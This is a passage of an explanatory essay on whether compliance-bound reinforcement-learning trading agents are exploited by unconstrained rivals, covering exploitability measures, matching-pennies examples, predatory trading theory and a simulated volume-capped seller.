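# Rule-bound and unconstrained learning agents in competitive markets: is the agent that keeps the rules exploited?

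## What it means for a rule-bound agent to be exploited

When several computer programs trade in the same market and learn by trial and error which actions bring profit, one of them may have to follow compliance rules that the others can ignore. Suppose a program must sell 100,000 shares in a trading day of 390 minutes without ever exceeding 10% of market volume, while its rivals have no such limit. Spread evenly, the order comes to about 256 shares a minute, and the program can finish only if at least a million shares change hands during the day. A rival that knows about the order and the cap can also predict the shortest time the selling could take. If the market trades 5,000 shares a minute, the program can sell at most 500 of them, so it needs at least 200 minutes. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*,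 gave a learning agent this task and asked whether other traders could exploit its predictable compliance, but left the question for future work.

The seller in this example is a rule-bound agent, a learning agent that must keep stated rules even when breaking them would be more profitable. An unconstrained agent trades in the same market and can take the actions those rules forbid. The seller's 10% limit is a participation cap. Another common rule is a ban on spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. People use "exploited" loosely for several things that can happen to a rule-bound agent, which can be distinguished with tools from the theory of learning and games.

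### Learning agents, games and rules

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s (for the seller, the shares left to sell, the time remaining and the orders waiting in the market), takes an action a (how many shares to offer, and at what price) and receives a reward r. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The seller's reward is mainly the negative of the implementation shortfall, which is the amount by which the average sale price falls below the price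 when the decision to sell was made.

A rule turns the agent's problem into a constrained Markov decision process. In the usual version, the agent maximises V(π) subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d, where cₜ is the cost of its behaviour at step t and d is a budget. A stricter version limits the actions themselves. The seller's cap does this by requiring vₜ ≤ 0.1 mₜ, where vₜ is what the agent sells in minute t and mₜ is what the whole market trades in that minute. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Turning Safety into Competence* that an agent can stay within an expected-cost budget and still commit rare, catastrophic violations. They add that a policy that meets its budget against the opponents it trained with may exceed it against new ones.

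Developers can make an agent keep a rule every time by adding a shield, a filter that replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one before it reaches the market. If the agent tries to sell 800 shares when the cap is 500, the shield sends an order for 500. Chatterji and Acar (2024) study a softer kind in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It lowers the probability of unsafe actions in proportion to their risk, so the agent may still sometimes take them. An experiment on an agent with a budget or a soft shield is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that can never break its rule.

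With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, written (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ). N is the set of agents and S the set of states. Each agent i has its own actions Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ, and T gives the probability of each next state after the joint action of all the agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this differs from the single-agent model only in that the action and the reward each have one entry per agent. The seller's profit therefore depends on everyone else's policy, and how much the rule allows the seller to do can depend on the other agents too. In the model of *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with teams of cooperating agents, each agent's safety cost depends on the joint action. Under a percentage cap in a competitive market, the seller's allowance also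 depends on the joint action, since it shrinks whenever rivals trade less.

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most given everyone else's policies, π₋ᵢ: BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, πᵢ* ∈ BRᵢ(π*₋ᵢ) for every i. For a rule-bound agent, the maximum runs only over the policies its rules allow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar idea, the "restricted perceptions equilibrium", which is a best response within a limited class of policies, such as those that react only to prices. A rule-bound agent can do badly at such an equilibrium and still have no better policy among those its rules allow.

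When every other agent keeps a fixed policy, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and Garrido-Merchán states that its optimal policy there is exactly a best response. This no longer holds once the others learn as well, because the problem then changes while the agent is solving it. An experimenter can therefore measure exploitation by freezing the rule-bound agent, training a rival against it with any standard method, and recording what the frozen agent loses.

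### Three measures

Let V(π, ρ) be the agent's expected payoff when it uses policy π against rivals who use ρ. Write u for the policy of the unconstrained agent and c for the policy of the rule-bound one. The original rivals are ρ₀, and ρ_c are the same rivals after they have retrained against c for their own profit. Then:

- Direct cost of the rule = V(u, ρ₀) − V(c, ρ₀)
- Response loss = V(c, ρ₀) − V(c, ρ_c)

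The direct cost is what the agent gives up by keeping the rule while its rivals behave as before. The response loss is how much more it loses once its rivals have adapted to it, and a negative response loss is a gain. A test against historical data, or against simulated traders that never learn, can measure only the direct cost.

The response loss alone does not show that the rule caused the loss, because an agent bound by no rule can also have a large one. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in a two-state zero-sum game. The unconstrained agent plays its first action 80% of the time and earns 6.71 against one fixed opponent. That opponent plays badly, so the agent earns more than the value of the game, 4.74, which is the most it could guarantee itself by perfect play. Against an opponent that best-responds, the same policy earns −1.26, so its response loss is almost 8.

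Trained agents show the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies that had learned in two-player games and trained a new exploiter against each. Against policies from three multi-agent training methods, the exploiters reached success rates between 0.90 and 0.96. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a milder case in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, where a learner facing two frozen copies of a trained agent still earned about 0.25 units a round against the agent's more advanced versions. Neither test involved a compliance rule, but a learning rival can find weaknesses in any frozen policy that isn't perfect.

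So the comparison needs an unconstrained agent that has gone through the same treatment. With ρ_u for rivals retrained against u:

- Exploitation due to the rule = [V(c, ρ₀) − V(c, ρ_c)] − [V(u, ρ₀) − V(u, ρ_u)]

Adding the direct cost to this figure cancels the terms with ρ₀ and leaves V(u, ρ_u) − V(c, ρ_c), the total cost of the rule once rivals have adapted to whichever agent they face. The total cost can be small even when the response loss is large, if rivals would have done nearly as much damage to the agent without the rule.

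Response loss is closely related to exploitability, a measure used in research on games. For two-player zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses, Wu and colleagues define exploitability as the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against the worst possible opponent. Response loss instead uses the rivals the agent used to face as its baseline, because a trading firm wants to know what will change. It also assumes that rivals train for their own profit, which in a two-player zero-sum game is the same as training to hurt the agent. In a market with customers and other firms, the most profitable policy for a rival may not be the one that hurts the agent most. A trader that would lose money to damage a competitor is a different problem from one that profits from the competitor's rules.

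Measured figures usually understate the true response loss. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games, so researchers train an exploiter instead, and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that an imperfect exploiter gives only a lower bound. That bound is sometimes far below the true value. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters against crude poker players whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. Against a player that always calls, the exploiter found 69% of the available profit. Exploitation due to the rule is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be overstated or understated. An exploiter that detects a volume cap quickly, but the unconstrained agent's subtler habits slowly or not at all, will make the rule look worse than it is.

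### Matching pennies

A game with two coins illustrates the measures. The agent and a rival each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 from the rival if the coins match and loses 1 to the rival if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability p and the rival with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

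Now suppose a rule requires the agent to show heads at least 70% of the time, and it does so exactly 70% of the time. Against a 50/50 rival it still averages 0, because 2q − 1 is zero. The rule causes no direct loss, and anyone who tested it only against this rival would conclude that it was harmless. A rival that learns will switch to tails every time. The agent then wins an average of three rounds in ten and loses seven, for an average payoff of −0.4 a round. An unconstrained agent playing 50/50 averages 0 against any rival, so the whole loss of 0.4 a round is exploitation due to the rule.

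More training would not help this agent. To do better against a rival that always shows tails, it would have to show fewer heads, which the rule forbids. A rule requiring heads at least 40% of the time would not cause this problem, because the agent could still play 50/50. For any required share k above one half, the agent loses at least 2k − 1 to a rival that adapts.

| Required share of heads | Agent's best allowed play | Payoff against a 50/50 rival | Payoff once the rival adapts |
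|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% heads | 0 | 0 |
| At least 40% | 50% heads | 0 | 0 |
| At least 55% | 55% heads | 0 | −0.1 |
| At least 70% | 70% heads | 0 | −0.4 |
| At least 90% | 90% heads | 0 | −0.8 |

In a game like this, whether the agent can be exploited depends on whether the rule still lets it play an equilibrium policy. How strict the rule sounds and how often it constrains the agent are poor guides to this.

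The table assumes agents that play as well as their rules permit, but learning agents often play worse than that. If the unconstrained agent had learned imperfectly and showed heads 60% of the time, an adapting rival would take 0.2 a round from it. Only 0.2 of the 70% agent's 0.4 loss would then be due to the rule. An agent that had drifted to 70% heads under the 40% rule would also lose 0.4, but not because of the rule. Hardening, which means training that lowers an agent's response loss while its rules stay in force, could remove all of that loss but none of the loss under the 70% rule.

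How much a rival can exploit an agent also depends on the rival's own constraints. If the rival had to play heads between 40% and 60% of the time, it could take at most 0.08 a round from the 70% agent. Wu and colleagues prove that equilibrium policies under a perfect safety filter have zero exploitability, but their proof covers only opponents that also keep to safe policies.

Matching pennies cannot produce a negative response loss, because in a two-player zero-sum game a rival's best response never helps the agent. It can help in other games, such as one that Garrido-Merchán uses. In that game, the agent's first action earns it 2 if the rival plays its own first action and 4 if the rival plays its second. The agent's second action earns it 1 or 3 in the same two cases. The rival earns 1 if both pick the same-numbered action and 0 otherwise. An unconstrained agent always plays its first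 action, since that earns more whatever the rival does. The rival answers with its first action, and the agent gets 2.

Suppose a rule then lets the agent take its first action at most 40% of the time. If the rival doesn't change its behavior, the agent's payoff drops from 2 to 1.4, a direct cost of 0.6. But the rival now does better with its second action, and once it switches, the agent earns 3.4. The response loss is −2, and the agent ends up 1.4 better off than it was before the rule. The rule has worked as a commitment, a limit on one's own choices that others can see and believe. A rival that could not observe or learn the agent's new policy would have had no reason to switch.

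### Lower profit, lower rank and exploitation

People often confuse three complaints about compliance rules: that the agent earns less than before, that it earns less than a rival, and that rivals exploit it. In an invented example, an agent earns 100 a day while it is free to spoof. When a rule bans it from spoofing and its rivals carry on as before, it earns 90. The lost 10 is a direct cost of the rule, since no rival has exploited the agent. A rival that still spoofs makes 110, all of it from other traders, so the agent now earns less than that rival but has lost nothing to it.

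Later the rivals learn that this agent's orders are always genuine and begin to trade ahead of them. The agent's earnings fall to 75, a response loss of 15. If the same rivals, retrained against the agent when it still spoofed, would have cut its earnings from 100 to 95, then exploitation due to the rule is 10. The full cost of the ban is 20, half of it direct cost. A study that reported only the rival's 110 and the agent's 75 would show a gap of 35, but not how much of that gap was money the agent lost.

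League tables also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning method to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium player, but a rival trained specifically to beat it won about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats. An exact calculation showed that the agent was slightly easier to exploit than a player choosing moves at random. The agent had no rule to keep, so the result bears on how to measure exploitation, not on how much an agent loses by keeping a rule.

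Wu and colleagues found a similar split in a simulated contest between four-legged robots, where a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They ranked nine methods by Elo, a rating computed from match results. The second-ranked method still lost heavily to its strongest opponent, whose wins exceeded its losses by at least 54% of their games. The top-ranked method's strongest opponent had a margin of 11%. The opponents came from a fixed pool and did not retrain against the robot under test, so an opponent trained specifically to exploit either method might have done better.

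An agent can also rank first in a market while being exploited. A large dealer that falls from 200 to 170 because smaller firms have learned its limits is being exploited by them, even though it still ranks first.

There are three broad views of what happens to a rule-bound agent among learning rivals. The first is that a known rule invites exploitation, since rivals can predict what the agent will do and plan around what it cannot do. The second is that rules do the agent little harm, because most of them still allow good policies, as the 40% rule does. The third is that a rule can help the agent when rivals see the limit and adjust to it, as in some models of two competing firms. Which view is right depends on whether the rule excludes policies the agent needs, whether rivals can detect the rule and learn to use it, whether their gains come from the agent or from someone else, and how much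 the agent can still vary its behaviour within the rule.

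## The case that a known rule invites exploitation

In matching pennies, the agent that had to show heads 70% of the time lost 0.4 a round once its rival adapted. The first view of rule-bound agents is that markets work the same way, because a rule removes some of the agent's choices and helps its unconstrained rivals predict what it will do next.

### Fewer choices in a zero-sum game

Part of this view rests on a proof. A policy π guarantees the agent whatever it earns against the rival that hurts it most, which is min over ρ of V(π, ρ). The agent's best guarantee is the highest such figure among the policies it may use. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the player exactly this amount. Let Π be the set of all policies and C the smaller set that the rule allows. Then:

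max over π in C of [min over ρ of V(π, ρ)] ≤ max over π in Π of [min over ρ of V(π, ρ)]

The inequality holds because every policy in C is also in Π, so the maximum on the right already covers every policy on the left. The two sides are equal only if C contains a policy that is optimal in Π. In matching pennies, the agent had such a policy under the 40% rule but not under the 70% rule.

In one exercise, Osborne and Rubinstein ask students to prove a version of this for strictly competitive games. If a player is barred from one of her actions, the new game has no equilibrium in which she earns more than before. They also ask for examples of other games in which she does earn more. The earlier game is one such example, since limiting the agent's first action left it 1.4 better off.

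The proof compares perfect play under the rule with perfect play without it. A learning agent that plays badly might earn more under a rule that happens to block its mistakes. The proof also does not establish how large the loss is, or whether a rival will find the policy that inflicts it. A rival needs information about the agent to find that policy, and a known rule provides some.

### What a rule tells rivals

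Rivals who know an agent's rules know what it will never do. If some of the large buy orders in a market are bluffs, a rival has to discount all of them. But if it knows that an order comes from an agent that never spoofs, it can take the order at face value and place its own buy order just ahead. If the price rises, the rival profits, and if the price starts to fall, it can sell to the agent at a small loss. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes this tactic, known as quote matching, as turning the waiting order into a free option. The option isn't fully reliable, because an agent that never spoofs can still change its mind and cancel.

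Rivals can also use a cap to work out how much the agent still has to trade. The seller with 100,000 shares could sell at most 500 a minute. After 100 minutes, a rival that knows the size of the order also knows that at least 50,000 shares remain. A seller without a cap might have finished by then. The seller can trade less than its cap allows, which leaves some doubt about its next order. But if it falls far enough behind, it has to sell the maximum every minute, and then rivals can predict both the direction and the size of its trades.

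Many trading desks already behave this regularly by choice. *Spatio-Temporal Autoregressions for High Dimensional Matrix-Valued Time Series* (2025) describes the percentage-of-volume algorithm, one of the most widely used ways to carry out a large order. The algorithm forecasts how many shares the market will trade in the next five minutes, sends an order for a fixed percentage of that number, such as 10%, and repeats this until the large order is filled. If the forecast is too high, the algorithm sends too big an order, and if it is too low, the algorithm takes longer to finish, which raises the risk that the price will move against the desk.

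Rivals can also change some of the limits. Suppose they account for half of the 5,000 shares traded each minute, and they stop trading. The seller's cap falls from 500 shares a minute to 250, and its order needs at least 400 minutes, ten more than the trading day has. Rivals can also make a percentage-of-volume algorithm sell faster, since it trades more whenever the market does. If other firms traded an extra 10,000 shares among themselves, a 10% algorithm would sell about 1,000 more.

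A price collar, which stops an agent from trading too far from the market price, has a similar weakness. In Borjigin and He's system, the agent may not sell more than a small percentage, such as 0.5%, below the best bid, which is the highest price any buyer currently offers. If the best bid is 100.00, the agent may not sell below 99.50. If rivals sell until the best bid is 99.00, that minimum falls to about 98.50. The collar therefore limits how far each order can be from the market price, but it doesn't protect the agent when rivals have already pushed that price down.

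### Predatory trading

Predatory trading means trading ahead of or alongside someone known to have to trade, in order to profit from the price move. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, gave the standard theory of it. In their model, a few large traders hold part of the supply of an asset, and long-term investors hold the rest. These investors buy more only if the price falls, and they don't try to predict where it is going. The price is

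p = μ − λ(S − X),

where μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the total supply, X is the number of shares the large traders hold between them, and λ is the amount by which each share they buy or sell moves the price.

Two more assumptions keep the large traders from buying until the price reaches μ. Each can hold only a limited number of shares, and trading too fast costs extra. At some point one or more of them run into financial trouble and have to sell everything at or above a minimum speed. The others learn immediately who is in trouble.

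In an example with one predator, two large traders hold 8 shares each and may hold up to 10, and each share traded moves the price by 1. The price is 116 when one of them has to sell all its shares. The other, the predator, sells its own 8 at the same time, so the price falls to 100 instead of 108. When the forced seller has finished, the predator buys 10 shares and the price recovers to 110. The forced seller gets an average of 108 a share instead of the 112 it would have got by selling alone, so it loses 32 and the predator gains 32. The long-term investors neither gain nor lose from the predation, because they buy the extra shares and sell them back at the same prices.

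The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, the level it will return to. It sells its last share at an average of 101 and can buy it back at an average of 100.50, because the forced seller is still pushing the price down. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish this from market manipulation because the predator profits from the other trader's effect on the price, not from its own.

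When there are several predators, each wants to buy its shares back before the others do. They start buying while the forced seller is still selling, so the price falls less far below its final level. The forced seller loses more if the predators can start selling first, so it does best to sell as fast as it can without paying extra for speed, which a capped seller may be unable to do.

Predators can also cause the forced sale. In a second version of the model, a trader must sell its holdings once its wealth falls below a threshold, and its rivals' selling can push it there. A stop-loss rule makes an agent sell once the price has fallen to a set level, so rivals that know the level can force a sale in the same way. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise firms to keep their risk management strategy confidential and flexible, but a rule that a regulator publishes and a shield enforces is neither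 confidential nor flexible.

The seller in the model is in financial trouble, whereas a compliant agent usually isn't, and the predators calculate their best response instead of learning it. But the seller has to keep trading when it would rather wait, just as a capped agent with a deadline does. The model is also relevant because it measures the seller's own loss as well as the predators' profit.

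### A capped seller and one rival

A smaller example shows who gets the money a capped seller loses when a rival sells first. The price starts at 100.00, every 10,000 shares traded move it permanently by 10 cents, and each trade executes at the new price. The capped seller has to sell 10,000 shares in each of two periods. A rival knows this, sells 10,000 shares first and buys them back afterwards.

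| Trade | Price without the rival | Price with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival sells 10,000 | – | 99.90 |
| Seller sells its first 10,000 | 99.90 | 99.80 |
| Seller sells its second 10,000 | 99.80 | 99.70 |
| Rival buys 10,000 | – | 99.80 |
| **Seller's average price** | **99.85** | **99.75** |

The seller gets 10 cents less on each of its 20,000 shares, losing $2,000. The rival sells 10,000 shares at 99.90 and buys them back at 99.80, for a profit of $1,000. Other traders gain the remaining $1,000, because they pay the seller $2,000 less but lose $1,000 to the rival. The rival couldn't do better with a larger or smaller block, since a block of x times 10,000 shares earns 1,000 × x(2 − x) dollars, which is highest when x is 1.

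In the model with one predator, the predator's profit equaled the seller's whole loss, because the predator traded in tiny steps and bore only part of the cost of its own effect on the price. Here the rival trades in a single block and bears all of that cost, so its profit is only half of the seller's loss. An experiment that measured only the rival's profit would understate the seller's loss by half.

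The $2,000 is a response loss, and the cap did not necessarily cause it. If the rival could also trade ahead of a seller with no cap, that seller would lose $2,000 too, whether it sold its 20,000 shares in one trade or two.

The cap makes a difference if the rival learns of the order only when it sees the first trade. The rival's best move is then to sell 5,000 shares between the seller's two trades. This earns the rival $250 and costs the capped seller $500, so the seller ends up $3,500 short of what its shares were worth at 100.00. A seller with no cap would sell about 13,300 shares in the first period, leaving less for the rival to anticipate, and would end up about $3,330 short. The cap therefore costs the seller about $170 in total, much less than the $2,000 in the table.

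The cost can be much larger when the order takes longer. In *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur*, Moallemi, Park and Van Roy (2008) calculated the best play for a seller with 20 periods to complete an order and for a rival that tries to work out how much is left to sell. With no rival, the seller does best to sell an equal amount in every period. Against a rival that best-responds, selling equal amounts can cost up to twice as much as the seller's equilibrium policy. The seller in this model had no rule to keep, but a cap of one twentieth of the order per period would force it to sell equal amounts, which would add no cost if there were no rival.

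A cap tends to forbid the seller's best defence. When the seller's order is large compared with other trading, the equilibrium policy is to concentrate the selling in a short period near the end, so that the rival learns little until it is too late to act. Moallemi and colleagues also tested a seller that chooses when to start but must then trade at a constant rate. It did better than one that sold equal amounts all day, but for mid-sized orders it still did almost 20% worse than the equilibrium policy.

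### Can the rival identify the seller?

The argument so far has mostly assumed that rivals know who has to trade, but traders work hard to hide this. They split large orders into small ones partly so that each reveals less of their intentions, as *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) explains. On an exchange where orders are anonymous, a rival may know that capped agents exist without knowing which trades are theirs.

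But a rival can learn about a seller without seeing its name. In the model of Moallemi and colleagues, the rival sees only price changes. It starts with a rough idea of how much the seller might hold and revises it after every period. How well this works depends on relative volume, which is the rival's uncertainty about the seller's whole position relative to the random trading in a single period. When relative volume is low, the rival can't tell the seller's trades from anyone else's, so the seller can ignore the rival and sell equal amounts each period. When it is high, the seller has to change its policy or pay heavily. A cap keeps each trade small, but the whole order can still be large compared with one period's random trading, and the rival can learn from the price changes that repeated small sales cause.

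This reply is limited because the rival in the model knows how trades move the price and which policy the seller uses, and has to infer only the size of the position. A rival that learns by trial and error has to discover all three from noisy profits, and experiments with trained rivals are needed to test whether it can.

### Do competing predators cancel the damage?

Predatory traders do less damage when more of them compete. Brunnermeier and Pedersen worked through cases in which a third of the large traders had to sell and the total number of shares stayed the same. With two predators, the price fell 3.3 below its final level before recovering. With six, it fell 0.8 below, and with 18, less than 0.3 below.

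The seller can still lose even when the dip disappears. If the predators hold enough of the asset at the start, the seller gets less than it would in a secret sale, however many predators there are. Their selling makes the price fall sooner, so the seller sells most of its shares after the fall. A small group might also behave like a single predator by agreeing to delay buying back. In the model, traders don't see each other's trades, so this requires an explicit agreement, but Brunnermeier and Pedersen think it might happen without one if traders could see them.

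Rivals may even help the seller. If they have enough unused capacity to buy, they compete for the shares as soon as the sale begins. Announcing the sale in advance, known as sunshine trading, then raises the seller's revenue. *Probabilistic aspects of finance* (2013) reports a similar result for markets where the price recovers very quickly after each trade. In those markets, a rival earns more by buying from the large seller than by selling alongside it.

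Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that there will not always be enough idle money to absorb a forced sale. Keeping money idle is expensive, so traders do it only if they expect to profit from an occasional shortage of buyers. If there were always enough idle money, each trader would want to invest more of its own money, until there was no longer enough. Predatory trading therefore happens some of the time in any equilibrium of their model. They make no similar argument for markets where prices recover quickly, and the case for exploitation is weaker there.

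### Does the rule bind?

A rule gives rivals little to exploit if it never changes what the agent does. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (2026) proves that, for two traders with limits on the positions they can hold, the equilibrium of the game without limits is still an equilibrium if the limits are wide enough.

In the simulated market of Borjigin and He, the 10% cap seldom mattered in normal conditions. An agent trained in the same way but free to break the rules breached the cap or the collar only 1.7 times in a day of 390 decisions. It would have broken a 5% cap almost every day, but never a 30% cap.

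The cap's effect also depended on how busy the market was. When Borjigin and He removed half of the market makers and random traders, the unconstrained agent often took 15% to 20% of the volume to finish on time, more than the capped agent was allowed to take. A cap that seems loose on an ordinary day can therefore restrict an agent when trading is thin, which is also when a given order usually moves the price more.

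The other traders in that simulation followed fixed rules and had no reason to trade less. Rivals that learn might have a reason, because a capped seller is allowed to sell less when the rivals reduce their trading. They would lose the profit on the trades they skipped, so holding back would be profitable only if the seller's order was large or the rivals supplied much of the market's volume.

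## The case that keeping the rules costs little

On the second view of rule-bound agents, most compliance rules seldom change what an agent does, so keeping them should cost it little. The main evidence comes from Borjigin and He, who trained the 100,000-share seller under a 10% cap. It sold at almost the same average price as an agent free to break the cap.

### The capped seller in a simulated market

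Borjigin and He built their market in ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which many small trading programs send orders to an exchange. One stock trades on two exchanges, each with a market maker, a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. Another 1,000 agents trade at random, and 100 value investors trade when the price strays from what they think the stock is worth. Ten momentum traders buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling, so they can deepen a fall that the seller's own orders started.

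The seller must keep to the 10% cap on each exchange separately and to the price collar. It also may not trade with itself, for example by buying on one exchange the shares it is selling on the other. The ban on self-trading had no effect on the results, because the agent could only sell.

The agent learned over 4,000 simulated days. Its reward was the negative of its implementation shortfall, minus $0.001 for each share still unsold at the end of the day. Whenever it proposed an action that would have broken a rule, Borjigin and He also deducted $0.005 times the size of the violation.

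These penalties discourage violations, while a shield prevents them by correcting the agent's orders. If 2,000 shares have recently traded on an exchange and the agent proposes to sell 300 there, the shield cuts the order to 200. It also raises any price that is too low to the lowest one allowed. The agent then learns from what the corrected order earned.

Borjigin and He then ran the agent for 100 new simulated days. They compared it with an unconstrained agent and with two standard methods that do not learn. One sells the same number of shares every minute, and the other sells in proportion to expected trading volume.

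| Seller | Average shortfall (basis points) | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound agent | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Unconstrained agent | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| In proportion to volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Equal amounts | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |

On a $10 million order, the rule-bound agent's shortfall comes to $2,150 (2.15 basis points, or hundredths of a percent) and the unconstrained agent's to $2,050 (2.05 basis points), so keeping the rules costs $100. The difference was not statistically significant, since two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large in about 30% of such tests (p ≈ 0.3).

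The gap between the two agents stayed small when conditions got worse. When Borjigin and He removed half of the market makers and random traders, the shortfall was about 3.1 basis points for the rule-bound agent and 3.0 for the unconstrained one. When they raised the delay in sending and receiving messages from 50 to 500 milliseconds, the shortfall grew by about 0.4 basis points for the rule-bound agent and 0.5 for the unconstrained one.

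The level of the cap mattered much more. With a 5% cap, the rule-bound agent's shortfall was about 3.5 basis points, worse than selling equal amounts under the usual 10% limit. The shortfall fell to 2.15 with a 10% cap, 2.0 with 20%, 1.9 with 30% and 1.85 with 50%. Raising the cap from 5% to 10% saved about 1.35 basis points, and raising it from there to 50% saved only another 0.3.

### Why a rule can be cheap

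A simple model shows why a volume cap may not restrict a seller. Suppose that selling v shares in a minute when the market trades m shares costs an amount proportional to v²/m, because larger sales push the price down further and a busier market absorbs them more easily. The cheapest way to sell Q shares in a day minimises Σ vₜ²/mₜ subject to Σ vₜ = Q. The solution is vₜ = (Q/M)mₜ, where M is the day's total volume, so the seller takes the same share of the volume in every minute. If 2 million shares trade during the day, a seller with 100,000 shares takes 5% of each minute's volume, and a 10% cap has no effect. The seller would exceed 10% only for some other reason, such as an unusually good price.

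Some rules require little more than a profit-seeking agent would do anyway. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) studies a test for sellers whose pricing programs might be colluding. A seller looks innocent if its "calibrated regret" shrinks towards zero, meaning it could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. A seller that learns to respond well to the market tends to meet this standard without trying. It may still have to change its program to meet the audit's other requirements, and it gives up whatever it would have earned by colluding.

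When a rule prevents an agent from following its preferred plan, the agent can replan, and small changes to a good plan usually reduce its payoff very little. A worked example in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) allows an exact calculation of the loss. A seller serves two groups of equal size. At price p, demand is 2 − p in one group and 2 − 2p in the other. Without constraints, the seller would charge 1 and 0.5, for an average revenue of 0.75. If a fairness rule limits the price gap to 0.25, half the unconstrained gap, the best prices are about 0.83 and 0.58. Revenue falls to 0.729, a loss of less than 3%.

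A rule requiring one price for everyone would cost four times as much. The best single price is about 0.67, and revenue falls to 0.667, a loss of 11%. The loss grows with the square of the distance between what the seller wants and what the rule allows. Borjigin and He's results follow a similar pattern, in which loosening an already loose cap gains little but tightening a strict one loses a lot.

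Rules can also block actions that are both profitable and risky. The unconstrained agent in Borjigin and He's market sometimes sold so heavily that it drove down its own selling price, and its worst days were worse than the rule-bound agent's. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) found in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* that rules also reduce the risk that comes from training itself. They trained agents to divide money among ten funds and repeated the training five times with different random starting points. The total return of otherwise identical unconstrained agents varied by about 54 percentage points either way, compared with 5 to 9 points for agents trained to keep an investment mandate. A firm that trains and uses a single agent would not know whether it had got a good one.

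### A small direct cost

These reasons all concern the direct cost of a rule. So does Borjigin and He's result, because the other traders in their market could not learn. The momentum traders would sell into a falling price no matter who caused the fall, and they could not discover that one seller always stopped at 10%. A rule with no direct cost can still make an agent exploitable, as the 70% rule did in matching pennies.

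The estimate of the direct cost is also uncertain. A gap of 0.10 basis points with a p-value of 0.3 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.29. The rules might have helped slightly, or they might have cost nearly three times as much as the estimate. The intervals that Borjigin and He report around each average also look too narrow. They give ±0.10 for the rule-bound agent, but a standard deviation of 1.8 over 100 days implies about ±0.36.

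The "unconstrained" comparison agent had no shield, but Borjigin and He trained it with the same penalties for violations, so it had learned to avoid much of what the rules forbid. The results with looser caps suggest that this affected its performance. Agents with caps of 20%, 30% and 50% all had smaller shortfalls than its 2.05 basis points. An agent with no cap can do everything that an agent with a 50% cap can do, so with good training its shortfall should be no more than 1.85. On that basis, the 10% cap cost about 0.3 basis points instead of 0.1, which is still small and within the noise.

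In another test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through the day. During a burst of trading soon afterwards, the agent sold about 20% of a minute's volume and got slightly better prices for the extra shares. So the cap stopped the agent from making some profitable trades, though these added little to the average.

Borjigin and He suggest that rivals that adapt might trade ahead of the agent if they know it will never take more than 10% of the volume. They expect most large firms to face similar limits, but point out that some traders break the rules or work from places with looser rules. They propose training rule-bound and unconstrained agents together in one simulation to test whether the cap becomes a disadvantage.

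Borjigin and He's design could make the cap easier for rivals to rely on. It includes an audit based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a firm prove it had kept its rules without revealing its trades. They only mimicked this step, without generating actual proofs. Such proofs, if published, would conceal the size and timing of a firm's orders but confirm that its cap was real.

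### Penalties, multipliers and shields

How developers impose a rule determines whether the agent can break it and how much rivals can predict. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc, where c is the size of the violation and λ is the fixed penalty per unit of violation. With Borjigin and He's penalty of $0.005 a share and no shield, an agent would gain by selling 100 shares more than its cap whenever doing so brought in more than $0.50 extra. Rivals can't count on such an agent to stop at the cap, but it isn't really bound by the rule.

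Yıldız and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their mandate had six rules on the mix of stocks, bonds and commodities, with different limits for rising markets, falling markets and crises. Unconstrained agents broke at least one rule on 96% to 98% of days. With a reward penalty, agents still did so on 33.4% of days, because stocks did well during the test and holding too many of them often earned more than the penalty took away.

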